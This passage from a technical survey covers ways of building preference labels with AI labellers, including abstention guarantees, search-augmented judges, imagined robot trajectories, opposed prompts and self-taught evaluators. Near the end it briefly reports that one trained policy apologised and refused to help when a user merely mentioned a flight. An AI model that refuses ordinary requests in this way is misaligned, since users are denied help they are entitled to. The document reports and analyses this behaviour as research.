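The upper bound allows for luck in the choice of human-labelled pairs. Suppose the limit is 10% disagreement. If the labeller disagrees with people on 12 of the 200 pairs above a threshold, the observed rate is 6% and the bound is about 9%, so the threshold passes. With 20 disagreements in 250 pairs, the observed rate is 8%, but the bound is about 11% and the threshold fails. The guarantee is

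$$P(\text{labeller agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \geq \lambda) \geq 1-\alpha$$

where λ is the threshold and α the limit. It holds for at least 90% of the possible draws of human-labelled pairs in these experiments.

The researchers tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with a target of 90% agreement. They repeated the test 1,000 times with different random splits of the data.

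| Method | Pairs labelled | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 labels everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 labels pairs if its confidence is at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4 with a threshold that met the target on the human-labelled pairs, no upper bound | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three models in turn, with the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Taking the labeller's confidence at face value failed in most runs, and asking a model to state its confidence as a number is worse. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) tested four models on three benchmarks in *SCOPE* and found that stated confidence separated right labels from wrong ones no better than chance.

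Abstention is good at catching ambiguous pairs. When Jung and colleagues collected several human opinions on each pair from Chatbot Arena, an average of 90% of people agreed with the majority on pairs the system labelled, compared with 82% on pairs it declined. Confident mistakes can still pass, because the guarantee limits the average error rate over all accepted labels, not the rate for each kind of pair. If 900 easy pairs have correct labels and 100 hard ones all have wrong labels, the overall error rate is 10%. Mistakes that consistently favour longer answers could also fit within the limit, and a reward model would learn from them.

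The guarantee also assumes that new pairs resemble the ones people labelled. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by setting the thresholds on some chatbots' answers and applying them to answers from other chatbots. The method still met its target more than 90% of the time. Reinforcement learning is probably a harder test, because the answers keep changing as the policy improves.

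SCOPE needs only two queries for each pair. It averages the probabilities from both orders, as RLAIF does, and declines if the average is too close to 50%. A labeller that gives option A a probability of 55% in both orders passes a swap check, but SCOPE treats the pair as nearly a toss-up. SCOPE may also accept a pair that fails a swap check if the average is clear enough. Its rule for the threshold is simpler too. Among *n* accepted pairs with human labels, it allows at most α*n* − 1 errors, where α is the error limit. With a limit of 10%, 500 accepted pairs may include 49 errors. Its guarantee is weaker than that of Jung and colleagues because it applies on average over many draws of human-labelled pairs.

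On Chatbot Arena pairs, Llama-3.1-70B agreed with people 81.0% of the time when it labelled every pair using both response orders. With a 10% error limit, SCOPE accepted 58.3% of the pairs at 90.1% accuracy. The earlier estimate values a label with accuracy *a* at (2*a* − 1)² of a perfect one. Averaged over all the original pairs, the full set is then worth 0.38 perfect labels per pair and the accepted set 0.375. If errors are random, declining the doubtful pairs therefore barely changes the training value of the labels. It helps when a more accurate labeller can take those pairs.

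### Handing the doubtful pairs over

Jung and colleagues hand doubtful pairs to a stronger model. In their Chatbot Arena test, with a target of 85% agreement, the system labelled 63.2% of pairs and used GPT-4 for only 17.5% of those. Whether this saves money depends on how they estimate confidence. With five sets of examples for each pair, the procedure cost 2.8 times as much as running GPT-4 once on every pair. With one set, it cost about a third less than GPT-4 and still labelled 60.9% of the pairs.

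A stronger model may make the same factual errors as the weaker one. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), from the same researchers as SCOPE, uses a web search for doubtful cases instead. The judge first decides whether a single answer is correct without searching. If its confidence is too low, a program searches for the question and adds the top three results to the prompt, and the judge tries again. If its confidence is still too low, it abstains. The method sets the thresholds for searching and abstaining together, using human-checked or reference answers.

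With errors limited to 20%, a Qwen3-8B judge without search could label only 7% of another Qwen3-8B model's answers to Natural Questions, a benchmark of real search queries. With search, it could label 82%. Answers from the larger Llama-3.1-70B were harder to judge, and the share that could be labelled rose only from 22% to 47%. In 14% to 29% of cases, the search results made the judge less certain. With errors limited to 5%, none of the four judges could label more than 1% of the Llama model's answers to these questions.

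Search results change over time, which could invalidate the thresholds. Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches for two of the benchmarks about three months later. Many of the top pages had changed, but the error rates stayed within the limits. Searching helps when the judge lacks a fact, but it probably does little for questions of taste, because the web has no answer to check against.

When a judge declines to choose between two replies, people can label the pair instead. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) includes this option. When there are more than two candidates, a shortlist can reduce the work left for people. The method in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) first produces a shortlist that is likely to contain the response people would prefer, and picks a single winner only if it can certify that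 choice.

### Learning from a few human labels

Human labels can also correct the weight that a developer gives each judge. In a simple model with independent errors, a judge that is right with probability *p* should have a weight of

$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A judge that is right 70% of the time gets a weight of 0.85, and one that is right 30% of the time gets −0.85. The negative weight reverses the second judge's vote, making it as useful as the first judge's. Only a judge that is right exactly half the time has no effect on the result.

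*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) tested this idea on four benchmarks with panels of 38 to 174 judges. It used half of the labelled pairs to set the judges' weights and to fit a correction that turned the weighted vote into a probability. Keeping only the five most accurate judges made these probabilities worse on every benchmark, raising the log loss (a penalty for confident mistakes) by 19% to 123%. Before the correction, dropping weak judges sometimes helped. Developers who only need to pick a winner may therefore still prefer a small panel, while those who train on soft labels have more reason to keep the weak judges.

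Reversing a judge's labels is risky if the reason for its errors may change. In Findeis and colleagues' programming test, GPT-3.5-Turbo alone labelled 31% of pairs correctly, so reversing its labels would make them 69% accurate, almost as good as running the code. But this would work only because GPT-4 had written all of the wrong programs. A reward model trained on the reversed labels might simply learn to penalise GPT-4's style.

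Human labels can also show how much error remains in a large dataset without correcting any single label. Suppose a judge looks for failed answers, catching 80% of the failures but also flagging 10% of the good answers. If the true failure rate is θ, the judge flags a share of

$$0.10 + (0.80-0.10)\,\theta$$

so if it flags 24% of all answers, the failure rate is about 20%. In practice, nobody knows the judge's two error rates exactly. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate them together with the failure rate, using a small set with human labels and a much larger set with only the judge's. They keep the error rates within a plausible range calculated from the human labels. This reduced the mean squared error of the estimate by up to about 9%, or up to about 30% when they estimated the rates separately for different levels of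 judge confidence. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

### Choosing which pairs to ask about

A developer can also avoid paying for queries that the labeller will decline. When a robot's early movements look alike, abstentions can use up much of the query budget. SPEAR therefore scores each possible pair before asking:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{labeller answers}) \times \text{expected information}$$

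A small network estimates the first term by comparing the two images, having learned from earlier queries which pairs the labeller declined. The second term measures how much an answer would reduce uncertainty about the reward. For example, if half of a group of reward models give movement A a 90% chance of being preferred and the other half give it 10%, an answer would provide about 0.53 bits of information. If the models were instead split between 70% and 30%, it would provide 0.12 bits. But if the labeller has a 20% chance of answering the first question and a 95% chance of answering the second, the scores are 0.106 and 0.113, so the less informative pair scores slightly higher. SPEAR then chooses a varied batch from the high-scoring pairs to avoid repeating similar questions.

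On a simulated drawer-opening task, Wu and colleagues compared this with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that picks pairs at random, using the same labeller for both. The table shows what each method needed to reach a 30% success rate. The last two rows follow from the first two.

| | RL-VLM-F | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1,640 | 960 |
| Abstentions | 55.5% | 29.6% |
| Queries without a label | About 910 | About 284 |
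| Usable labels | About 730 | About 676 |

SPEAR used 680 fewer queries, and about 626 of those were avoided abstentions. The two methods needed nearly the same number of usable labels, so the selection saved queries mainly by avoiding unanswerable pairs rather than by finding much more informative ones. Total time fell from 13.6 hours to 9.1, which includes about 45 minutes to train the network that predicts abstentions. This is one task with a modest success rate, so the saving may differ on other tasks.

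The network predicts only whether the labeller will answer, so a pair that always gets a confident wrong answer can score as highly as one that gets a correct answer. Selecting pairs that look different also gives the reward model fewer examples of small but important differences, such as whether the gripper has closed firmly on a handle.

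## Training examples the labeller writes itself in robot control

Choosing pairs carefully helps only if the robot has already produced something worth comparing. Early in training on a task like Button Press, the store may hold thousands of movements, none of which presses the button. Even with perfect labels, a reward model trained on these pairs learns only which failures are less bad. RL-SaLLM-F has the labeller write the missing successful movements. Tu and colleagues call them imagined trajectories, because they are only lists of coordinates that no robot, real or simulated, carries out.

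### From a label to an imagined movement

The method adds a writing step after the swap check:

1. GPT-4o-mini compares two recorded movements, and the pair passes the swap check.
2. The program stores the pair and asks for a new movement that achieves the goal better than the winner. The prompt gives the winner's first step, and the new movement has to start there.
3. The program checks that the reply has the right number of steps and the right data format.
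4. If it does, the program stores a second pair, made up of the imagined movement and the recorded winner, with the imagined movement as the preferred one.

The labeller never compares the two movements in the second pair. That pair has a label by construction, meaning that the preference follows from how the program made the pair. The prompt requires the gripper to move smoothly to the object, touch it as quickly as possible and push it to the target, and the object to obey the laws of physics.

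In the Button Press query described earlier, GPT-4o-mini preferred the movement in which the gripper drifts slightly closer to the button. It then wrote a ten-step movement from the same starting point. The table gives distances calculated from the coordinates of both movements.

| Step | Recorded winner: gripper to button | Imagined movement: gripper to button | Imagined movement: button to target |
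|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.510 | 0.510 | 0.094 |
| 5 | 0.507 | 0.509 | 0.094 |
| 6 | 0.505 | 0 | 0.082 |
| 10 | 0.494 | 0 | 0.003 |

The imagined gripper hardly moves for five steps, and at step 5 it is slightly further from the button than the recorded gripper. At step 6 it jumps 0.51 units to the button, whereas the largest single step in either recorded movement is about 0.015 units. From then on the gripper and the button have identical coordinates, and the button covers half of its distance to the target in the last step.

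The imagined movement also leaves out a detour that a real arm would have to take. The button needs to move towards larger values of the second coordinate, but the gripper starts beyond the target on that side, so it would have to go round and push from the other direction.

It therefore breaks the prompt's conditions on smoothness and physics but passes the check, which covers only length and format. A reply in which the gripper never moved would also pass, and the program would store it as the better movement. The label here is still almost certainly right, because a scripted teacher that rewards closeness and pressing would prefer a movement with the gripper on the button for five of its ten steps.

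### Why an impossible movement can help

Tu and colleagues argue that imagined movements need not be physically possible, for two reasons. The reward model scores one state at a time, so how the gripper reached that state shouldn't matter. The policy learns only from movements that the simulator produced and the reward model re-scored, so it never imitates imagined ones.

The Bradley-Terry loss makes it possible to work out what the reward model learns from such a pair. Let *P* be its current probability that the imagined movement wins. For each state *w* in the imagined movement and each state *l* in the recorded one, the slopes of the loss are

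$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(s^{w}_t)} = -(1-P), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r(s^{l}_t)} = 1-P$$

so training raises every score in the imagined movement and lowers every score in the recorded one, all with equal force. Both movements begin in the same state, where the two pushes cancel. In the example they nearly cancel at steps 2 to 5 as well, because the positions are almost the same. The remaining pushes raise the scores of states with the gripper on the button and lower those of states with the gripper half a unit away. This is a correct lesson about pressing buttons, and the impossible jump does little to spoil it.

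The reward model can also learn it quickly. RL-SaLLM-F limits each state's reward to between −1 and 1. If the last five imagined states each score 0.6 more than the recorded ones, the total gap is 3 and *P* is already 95%, so the pair has little further effect on training.

The argument has some weak points, though. In RL-SaLLM-F, a "single state" contains the positions at the current and previous steps, so the reward model's input includes the jump at step 6. The model could learn to reward sudden large movements, although only one state in ten carries this false signal. The example also omits how far the gripper is open, which is part of the reward model's input, so the program has to get that value from somewhere else.

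The missing route may matter more, because the imagined movement leaves out the states between the start and the button, and their scores depend on how the reward model generalises. The model may well give higher scores to states closer to the button, which helps if the direct path works. If the arm has to go round an obstacle, the reward should sometimes rise as the gripper moves away from the button, and the model can't learn this from the imagined pair. It has to learn it from recorded pairs, which are hard for the labeller to judge.

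The assumption that the imagined movement is better than the recorded one also becomes weaker as the policy improves. Suppose a recorded segment begins with the button already pressed and the arm holding it there. No continuation can improve on that, but the program still prompts GPT-4o-mini for one and stores it as the winner. The reward model then learns to score GPT-4o-mini's movement above an equally good recorded one.

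### Direct and indirect effects

Imagined movements can improve training directly by giving the reward model pairs whose options differ widely, including states in which the task is complete. They can also help indirectly, because a better reward model improves the policy, which then produces recorded pairs that are easier to judge.

The labeller does not label the imagined pairs, so only the indirect effect can raise label accuracy. The table compares accuracy with the swap check alone to accuracy with both the swap check and the imagined movements.

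| Task | Swap check only | Swap check and imagined movements | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press | 64.79% | 72.30% | 7.5 |
| Door Open | 60.60% | 65.21% | 4.6 |
| Door Unlock | 66.25% | 71.66% | 5.4 |
| Handle Pull | 65.89% | 67.73% | 1.8 |

The average score rises from 64.4% to 69.2%, but only the pairs being judged changed. GPT-4o-mini and its judging prompt stayed the same, and the model learned nothing from the movements it wrote. Any labeller, including a person, would probably have scored higher on the later pairs, so the rise is weak support for Tu and colleagues' claim that the approach directly improves the labeller's reliability.

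Part of the gain could also come from the check discarding more pairs in one version than in the other. Runs without the check, where no pairs are discarded, rule this out on Button Press, since accuracy still rose from 58.2% without imagined movements to 63.06% with them. The pairs themselves must have become easier to label, at least on this task.

Changing the wording of the question did not have a similar effect. When Tu and colleagues added a model answer to the labelling prompt for Button Press, accuracy went from 72.3% to 71.8%. This is only one variation of one prompt, but it fits the view that the labeller struggled mainly with the material rather than the instructions.

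### Testing the reward model on fixed data

Label accuracy during training is a poor measure of the reward model, since each version of the pipeline labels pairs from its own policy. Tu and colleagues therefore tested how well the finished reward models from both versions ranked the same set of movements, taken from a public dataset for an agent with a 50% success rate.

| Task | Reward model trained without imagined movements | Reward model trained with them | Gain (points) |
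|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 64.04% | 71.08% | 7.0 |
| Door Open | 69.87% | 74.50% | 4.6 |
| Button Press | 66.74% | 77.31% | 10.6 |

The paper reports averages of 66.88% and 74.53%, although its three figures for the full method average 74.30%, a discrepancy too small to matter. Since the test pairs are identical, the gain must come from the reward models, so this is the better evidence that imagined movements improve what the policy learns from.

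The test does not separate the direct effect of the imagined pairs from their indirect effect. In the full method, the reward model trained on imagined pairs, but also on recorded pairs that came from a more successful policy and had more accurate labels. To isolate the direct effect, one would save the recorded pairs and labels from a single run and train two reward models on them, adding the imagined pairs to only one. The test also provides no evidence about the labeller, which takes no part in it.

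Tu and colleagues think the full method does better because its training data covers more successful movements, so it can distinguish good movements from bad ones in a dataset of mixed quality. This explanation is plausible, but it also limits how far the result applies to early training. A reward model can score well on such data by recognising success. A policy that has never succeeded needs a reward model that can rank failures, and a dataset in which half of the attempts succeed only partly tests this ability.

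A comparison on the Drawer Open task gives some idea of how much recognising success helps. Tu and colleagues trained a policy with RL-VLM-F, which labels pairs of images and adds no imagined movements. The policy reliably found the drawer handle but did not pull the drawer open, whereas the RL-SaLLM-F policy did both. They suspect that RL-VLM-F's policy failed because it lacked the imagined movements. However, RL-VLM-F also learns its reward from images and RL-SaLLM-F from coordinates, and the researchers treat the comparison only as a reference point.

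### Whether the imagined movement is really better

On Button Press, RL-SaLLM-F draws 2,000 pairs in a full run and keeps about 1,270 after the swap check. If every written movement passes the format check, it adds another 1,270 imagined pairs, so half of the reward model's training pairs have unverified labels. The share of correct labels in the whole dataset rises from 72% to 86% if all of those labels are right, but falls to 61% if only half are. Writing the movements adds only about $0.56 to the labeller fees for a run, so the accuracy of their labels matters far more than the cost.

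Errors in these labels would also be systematic, because the imagined movement is always labelled as the better one in its pair. If GPT-4o-mini makes the same mistake about the task each time, the reward model is trained on that mistake over a thousand times.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PRIMT*, tested RL-SaLLM-F on harder tasks from ManiSkill, another benchmark of simulated robot manipulation. These included stacking cubes and inserting a peg into a hole in the side of a box. RL-SaLLM-F struggled in the early stages. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty a language model has in writing good movements coordinate by coordinate when there are many state and action variables. They say this makes the assumption that its movements always win "highly misleading".

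This explanation is an interpretation of slow learning curves by a team with a competing method. The team also replaced the original labelling prompt with its own and used GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, though both changes should have helped RL-SaLLM-F if anything. The explanation does fit how the tasks differ. In Button Press, the prompt states the target position, so the labeller can write a successful example by copying the target's coordinates into the last step. Copying coordinates is not enough when a peg has to enter a hole at the right angle while the gripper keeps hold of it.

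Tu and colleagues also tried replacing the language model that writes the movements with a Decision Transformer, which treats control as predicting the next item in a sequence and continues a movement to reach a requested total reward. They trained it on 30 expert demonstrations and used its output as the imagined movements on Button Press, Drawer Open and Door Unlock. They report that it often did worse than GPT-4o-mini because it performed poorly in situations unlike those in its demonstrations. More demonstrations would help, but a developer who has many of them has less need for imagined movements.

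This result is better evidence about the shortage of demonstrations than about the two kinds of model. Still, a Decision Transformer learns from movements that a robot actually made, and GPT-4o-mini had no such examples, so the Decision Transformer should have had the advantage if realism mattered most. A written movement that reaches the goal from any starting state, even by an impossible route, may be more useful to the reward model than a realistic one that misses the goal.

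The imagined pairs cannot replace the labelled ones. When Tu and colleagues trained the reward model only on imagined pairs, learning became unstable. One likely reason is that every imagined pair compares a written movement with a recorded one, and the written movement is always marked as better. The reward model can then lower its loss by learning to recognise how GPT-4o-mini writes. In the example, the gripper and the button share exactly the same coordinates for five steps, which would be a reliable sign of a written movement. Favouring this sign happens to be useful, since bringing the gripper closer to the button is part of the task, but favouring other quirks of the writing may not be. Only pairs of recorded movements have two options with the same origin, so this shortcut doesn't help to rank them.

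### Generated movements without the assumption

PRIMT also has a language model create movements, but does not assume they are better. Before training starts, the model breaks the task into three to five phases and writes a program that carries them out. The pipeline runs the program with different starting positions and settings, such as the gripper's approach height. Such a program can calculate each position from the last, which makes jumps like the one in the Button Press example easier to avoid.

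The resulting movements go into the store before the policy has produced anything useful. When one of them is paired with a recorded movement, the labellers judge it like any other, so they can prefer the recorded movement if the program was bad. Wang and colleagues found that the labellers were undecided less often when these movements were included. The policy also learned faster at first, but its final performance was similar with or without them.

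PRIMT also writes examples during training, but unlike RL-SaLLM-F's, they are meant to be worse than the original. Once the labellers clearly prefer a movement, a language model copies it and slightly changes a step that was important for success, for example by closing the gripper a little late. It may also smooth the two or three steps on either side, but it leaves the rest unchanged. The labeller then compares the copy with the original, and the pipeline keeps the pair only if the labeller prefers the original.

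Spoiling a good movement is probably easier than improving a bad one, because there are many ways to miss a handle and few ways to grasp it. The small edit also gives the reward model more precise information. In ordinary Bradley-Terry training every state in a losing movement gets the same push, whether or not it contributed to the loss. PRIMT knows which steps the language model edited, so it can add a second loss:

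$$L_{\text{aux}} = \sum_{t \in E} \log\!\big(1 + e^{\,r(s^{c}_t) - r(s^{*}_t)}\big) + \sum_{t \notin E} \big(r(s^{*}_t) - r(s^{c}_t)\big)^2$$

where *E* is the set of edited steps, *s\** is a state in the original and *s^c* the matching state in the copy. The first sum rewards a higher score for the original at the edited steps, and the second keeps the scores equal everywhere else. An imagined movement from RL-SaLLM-F could not use this loss as it stands, since it can differ from the recorded one at every step after the first.

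The drawback is that PRIMT needs a good movement before it can make a spoiled version of it. Early in training, the only good movements may be those its programs supplied.

### A warm-up reward

SPEAR approaches the lack of useful early movements from another side. Wu and colleagues have the model write a reward function instead of a movement, following an earlier method called Text2Reward, and use it to train the policy at the beginning:

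1. The vision-language model reads a description of the task and of the robot's programming interface, and writes a reward function as code.
2. The policy trains on this warm-up reward. Meanwhile the labeller compares images from its attempts, and the reward model learns from the labels.
3. When the policy has stopped improving on the warm-up reward for a set number of episodes, SPEAR switches to the learned reward.
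4. After the switch, a random policy takes over for short periods, less and less often as training continues, so that the robot keeps trying new movements.

The warm-up reward only has to bring the gripper near the right object and into contact with it. Once the policy does this, its attempts differ in how far they get, so the labeller can compare them. In an ablation with a simulated labeller, adding the warm-up reward to a basic version of the method raised the success rate at the halfway point of training from 1.7% to 39.8%.

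Mistakes in the warm-up reward and mistakes in imagined movements have different consequences. SPEAR never trains its reward model on the warm-up reward, so after the switch the policy no longer directly follows the warm-up reward's errors. Those errors can still have a lasting effect if they led the policy to collect the wrong kind of movement. In RL-SaLLM-F, a bad imagined movement enters the reward model's training data labelled as the preferred one.

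Tests on six MetaWorld tasks show why SPEAR uses the written reward only temporarily. The table compares SPEAR's success rates over the last tenth of training with those of Text2Reward, which uses a written reward throughout, and RL-VLM-F, which uses only preference labels.

| Task | Written reward only | Preference labels only | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 34.8% | 33.9% | 86.4% |
| Drawer Close | 95.8% | 98.8% | 100.0% |
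| Button Press (from above) | 53.7% | 17.9% | 67.0% |
| Soccer | 8.9% | 75.4% | 95.1% |
| Door Close | 99.8% | 95.7% | 100.0% |
| Window Open | 87.7% | 69.2% | 84.9% |

On the soccer task, where the robot pushes a ball, the written reward alone was nearly useless. On Window Open it did slightly better than SPEAR, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the task's goal being close to a simple distance. SPEAR also chooses its pairs more carefully than RL-VLM-F does, so the warm-up reward does not account for all of its lead.

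Wu and colleagues restrict the written reward to quantities a real robot could measure, such as the distance between two objects, and forbid goal coordinates taken from the simulator. RL-SaLLM-F has no such restriction. Its prompts include the exact positions of the gripper, the button and the target, which GPT-4o-mini needs to write a movement that ends in the right place. On a real robot, cameras or other sensors would have to supply these positions.

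On a physical robot arm, SPEAR learned to open a drawer in 18,200 steps, or roughly five hours of movement, using 720 comparisons. A person had to put the drawer back after every attempt.

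## Text pairs whose label follows from how they were made

Language models can write a helpful or an unhelpful answer on request far more easily than they can write a robot's movements coordinate by coordinate. Developers of text models can therefore request a better and a worse answer and label the pair by what they requested, much as RL-SaLLM-F does with its imagined movements. They then don't have to judge the finished pair, which helps most when the available labeller is poor at judging.

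### Opposed prompts

*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) has a model answer every prompt twice. One version of the prompt ends by describing the assistant as giving a harmless response, and the other ends by describing it as giving a harmful one. The program stores the answer to the "harmless" version as the winner. The rest of the wording stays nearly the same, so that the answers differ mainly in harmfulness.

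In one conversation, the user wants to make an insulting claim about somebody. When LLaMA-7B, a small Meta model from 2023, answered the same ordinary prompt twice, both answers helped with the insult. As the labeller, it still gave one of them a 0.577 probability of being the better answer, which was a stronger preference than about 60% of those it gave on other pairs. With the opposed prompts, one answer called the claim a bad idea and warned of the consequences, while the other told the user to go ahead, so labelling that pair takes little judgement.

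Yang and colleagues trained reward models on both kinds of data, using labels or answers from LLaMA models of two sizes. The table gives the share of 2,000 human choices that each reward model predicted correctly.

| Model that made the data | Quality compared | Ordinary pairs, judged by the model | Opposed prompts, label by construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Harmlessness | 35.6% | 52.4% |
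| 7 billion parameters | Helpfulness | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| 30 billion parameters | Harmlessness | 45.7% | 55.9% |
| 30 billion parameters | Helpfulness | 66.2% | 66.7% |

Random errors in the labels would only have pulled the first figure towards 50%, so a score of 35.6% means that the small model's labels were systematically wrong. Reversing that reward model's preferences would have given 64.4%, well above the 52.4% from constructed labels, but a developer without human labels can't know that they need reversing. Yang and colleagues suggest two causes. Some of the judging instructions also asked for helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness, and a small model asked which answer is "less harmful" may pick the worse one just because the question contains the word "harmful".

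The constructed labels were not good either, since 52.4% is only about two standard errors above chance. Yet training on them produced a much better policy. People scored its answers 5.62 for harmlessness, compared with 3.38 for the policy trained on judged labels, on a scale where the two scores add up to nine.

This comparison changes both the pairs and the labels. To separate the two effects, Yang and colleagues kept the answers from the opposed prompts but had the model judge which answer in each pair was better. With the 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the constructed labels to the one trained on these judgments 86% of the time on harmlessness and 89% on story outlines. So the smaller model could write pairs of answers that differed in quality, but could not reliably tell which answer was better. With the 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 55%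 and 36%, so the advantage of constructed labels was small on harmlessness and reversed on story outlines.

Adding worked examples to the judging prompt improved the larger model's labels further. The reward model trained on those labels agreed with people on harmlessness 57.0% of the time, slightly more often than the one trained on constructed labels. However, the resulting policy often just apologised and said it was unsure how to help, even when a user had only mentioned taking a flight. Today's labellers are far more capable than either LLaMA model, so constructed labels are now more likely to help on tasks that are hard even for them.

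### An answer to a slightly different question

A language model asked to write a bad answer may produce one too obviously bad to teach a judge much. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to make bad answers more convincing. A model first answers the user's question normally, and this becomes the preferred answer. The model then writes a related question with a different meaning and answers it as well as it can, and this becomes the rejected answer to the original question. If the user asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet, the altered question might be about a cotton shirt. The second answer can be fluent and correct for the shirt, but its advice to use a hot wash doesn't help with the carpet.

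After one round of training on such pairs, the judge scored 83.8% on RewardBench. It scored 80.7% when the losing answers came from a prompt that simply asked for a bad answer.

The known winner also makes it possible to check the labeller's reasoning:

1. The program puts the winner first or second at random.
2. The current judge writes 15 assessments of the pair, each ending in a verdict.
3. The program discards the assessments that choose the loser and keeps one of the others at random. If all 15 choose the loser, it drops the pair.
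4. Training on the kept assessments produces the judge for the next round.

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues started with about 20,600 questions and trained Llama-3-70B in this way for five rounds. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to images with the much smaller Llama-3.2-11B. For open questions, the model makes the losing answer by changing details in a description. For example, a downtown skyline of 40 to 50 storeys becomes a quiet suburb with buildings of 10 to 15 storeys. For questions with short answers, the program samples 16 answers, takes the most common one as the winner if at least five agree, and uses a different one as the loser. The program keeps a pair only if the judge picks the known winner with the answers shown in either order. As the judge improved, the share of data that passed this filter rose from 19%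 to 43%.

| Judge | Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | RewardBench | 75.4% | 88.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | HelpSteer2, average of both orders | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | HelpSteer2, right in both orders | 56.5% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | MT-Bench | 77.8% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | VL-RewardBench | 38.3% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | Multimodal RewardBench | 49.9% | 53.9% |

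On RewardBench, the text judge surpassed a version given the same kind of training on human-labelled pairs, which peaked at 87.0%. Most of the gain came from safety and from a category of difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from 58.9% to 84.2%. In some of that category's pairs, the losing response answers a similar but different instruction, so the test partly resembles the training. On MT-Bench, which measures agreement with people's choices between chatbot answers, accuracy barely changed. The trained judge still had some position bias, scoring 85.5% on RewardBench when the winner came first and 91.1% when it came second.

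The filter is better at selecting good reasoning than at removing wrong labels. Suppose a constructed label is wrong and the judge rejects it nine times out of ten. The chance that at least one of 15 assessments supports the wrong winner is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%. If one does, the pair enters the training data with reasoning that supports the wrong label.

Lin and colleagues also tried using the datasets' correct answers as the winners. The most common answers worked better on visual questions and reasoning, partly because more of those pairs passed the filter, though some of the advantage remained with equal amounts of data. They note that a judge can choose the correct answer for a bad reason, such as its style, so a correct winner doesn't guarantee sound reasoning in the training data. But when the most common answer is wrong, the filter may well let it through, because the judge comes from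 the same model that usually gives that answer.

### The best and worst of many samples

In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) use a preference model to find pairs of ordinary answers that clearly differ in quality. They first train this model on half of the human labels for Reddit summaries. The policy then writes 64 summaries of each new post, and the preference model compares them in a tournament to find the best and the worst, which form a pair. A new reward model is trained on an equal mixture of these pairs and human-labelled ones. The labels still depend on the preference model's judgement, but it only has to tell the 64 summaries' extremes apart.

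This helps because the teacher ranks a pair more reliably when the two scores are further apart. Suppose each score is the summary's true quality plus a random error that varies just as much. The teacher would then rank 75% of randomly chosen pairs correctly. The highest and lowest of 64 scores are on average about four times as far apart as two random scores, and the teacher would rank over 99% of pairs chosen this way correctly.

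The results for summaries follow this pattern. In the last column, each reward model picks the best of 64 summaries, and a separate model compares that summary with an ordinary one.

| Pairs added to the human ones | Accuracy on human choices | Win rate of the chosen summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Two random samples, labelled by the teacher | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| The best sample and a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
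| The best and the worst sample | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Labelling random pairs made the reward model slightly worse, so the gain came from choosing the extremes and not just from having more data.

Pace and colleagues also prove a guarantee. If the teacher's probability for a pair is never off by more than ε, then with enough samples the label is correct with a probability of at least

$$1 - 2\varepsilon$$

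The factor of two arises because the teacher may overrate the pair it selects by up to ε, and may also underrate a truly clear-cut pair by up to ε and pass it over. With an error of at most 0.05, at least 90% of the labels would be right.

The "never" condition is hard to meet, however. Sixty-four summaries form 2,016 possible pairs, and searching for the most extreme pair tends to find cases where the teacher is most overconfident. If the teacher is biased towards long summaries, the search may choose the longest as the winner and the shortest as the loser for every post. Pace and colleagues saw no such decline with up to 64 samples, but the risk grows with the size of the search.

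### A larger model's answer as the winner

A still cheaper method takes the winning answer from a larger model and the losing answer from a smaller one, without comparing the two answers. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested it in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* on Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In the original recipe, GPT-4o scored answers from strong models, which cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead used answers from two small Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and always labelled the larger model's answer as the winner.

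Before preference training, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. DPO training on the new pairs raised this to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. The larger Qwen model, which wrote the winning answers, scored only 57.5 on the same benchmarks. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based label on 80.5% of the pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9.

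To explain how weak answers can improve a stronger model, Geng and colleagues analyse a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and α is the cosine of its angle to the correct direction. Its accuracy is 1 − arccos(α)/π. Suppose the student has α₀ = 0.8, the better teacher α_c = 0.3 and the worse one α_r = 0.1, which means accuracies of about 80%, 60% and 53%. Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. It can improve if

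$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,s$$

where *s* measures how far the difference between the teachers reinforces the student's own errors. The left side is 0.2 × 0.36, or 0.072, even though both teachers are much worse than the student. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors rarely line up, so *s* is usually small. Real language models often share errors, which makes this assumption less safe for them.

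The method did not work with every pair of models. Training Tülu 3 to prefer answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter versions made it worse than before. During training, the probabilities of both the winning and the losing answers fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that Tülu 3 was learning to avoid losing answers that were better than its own.

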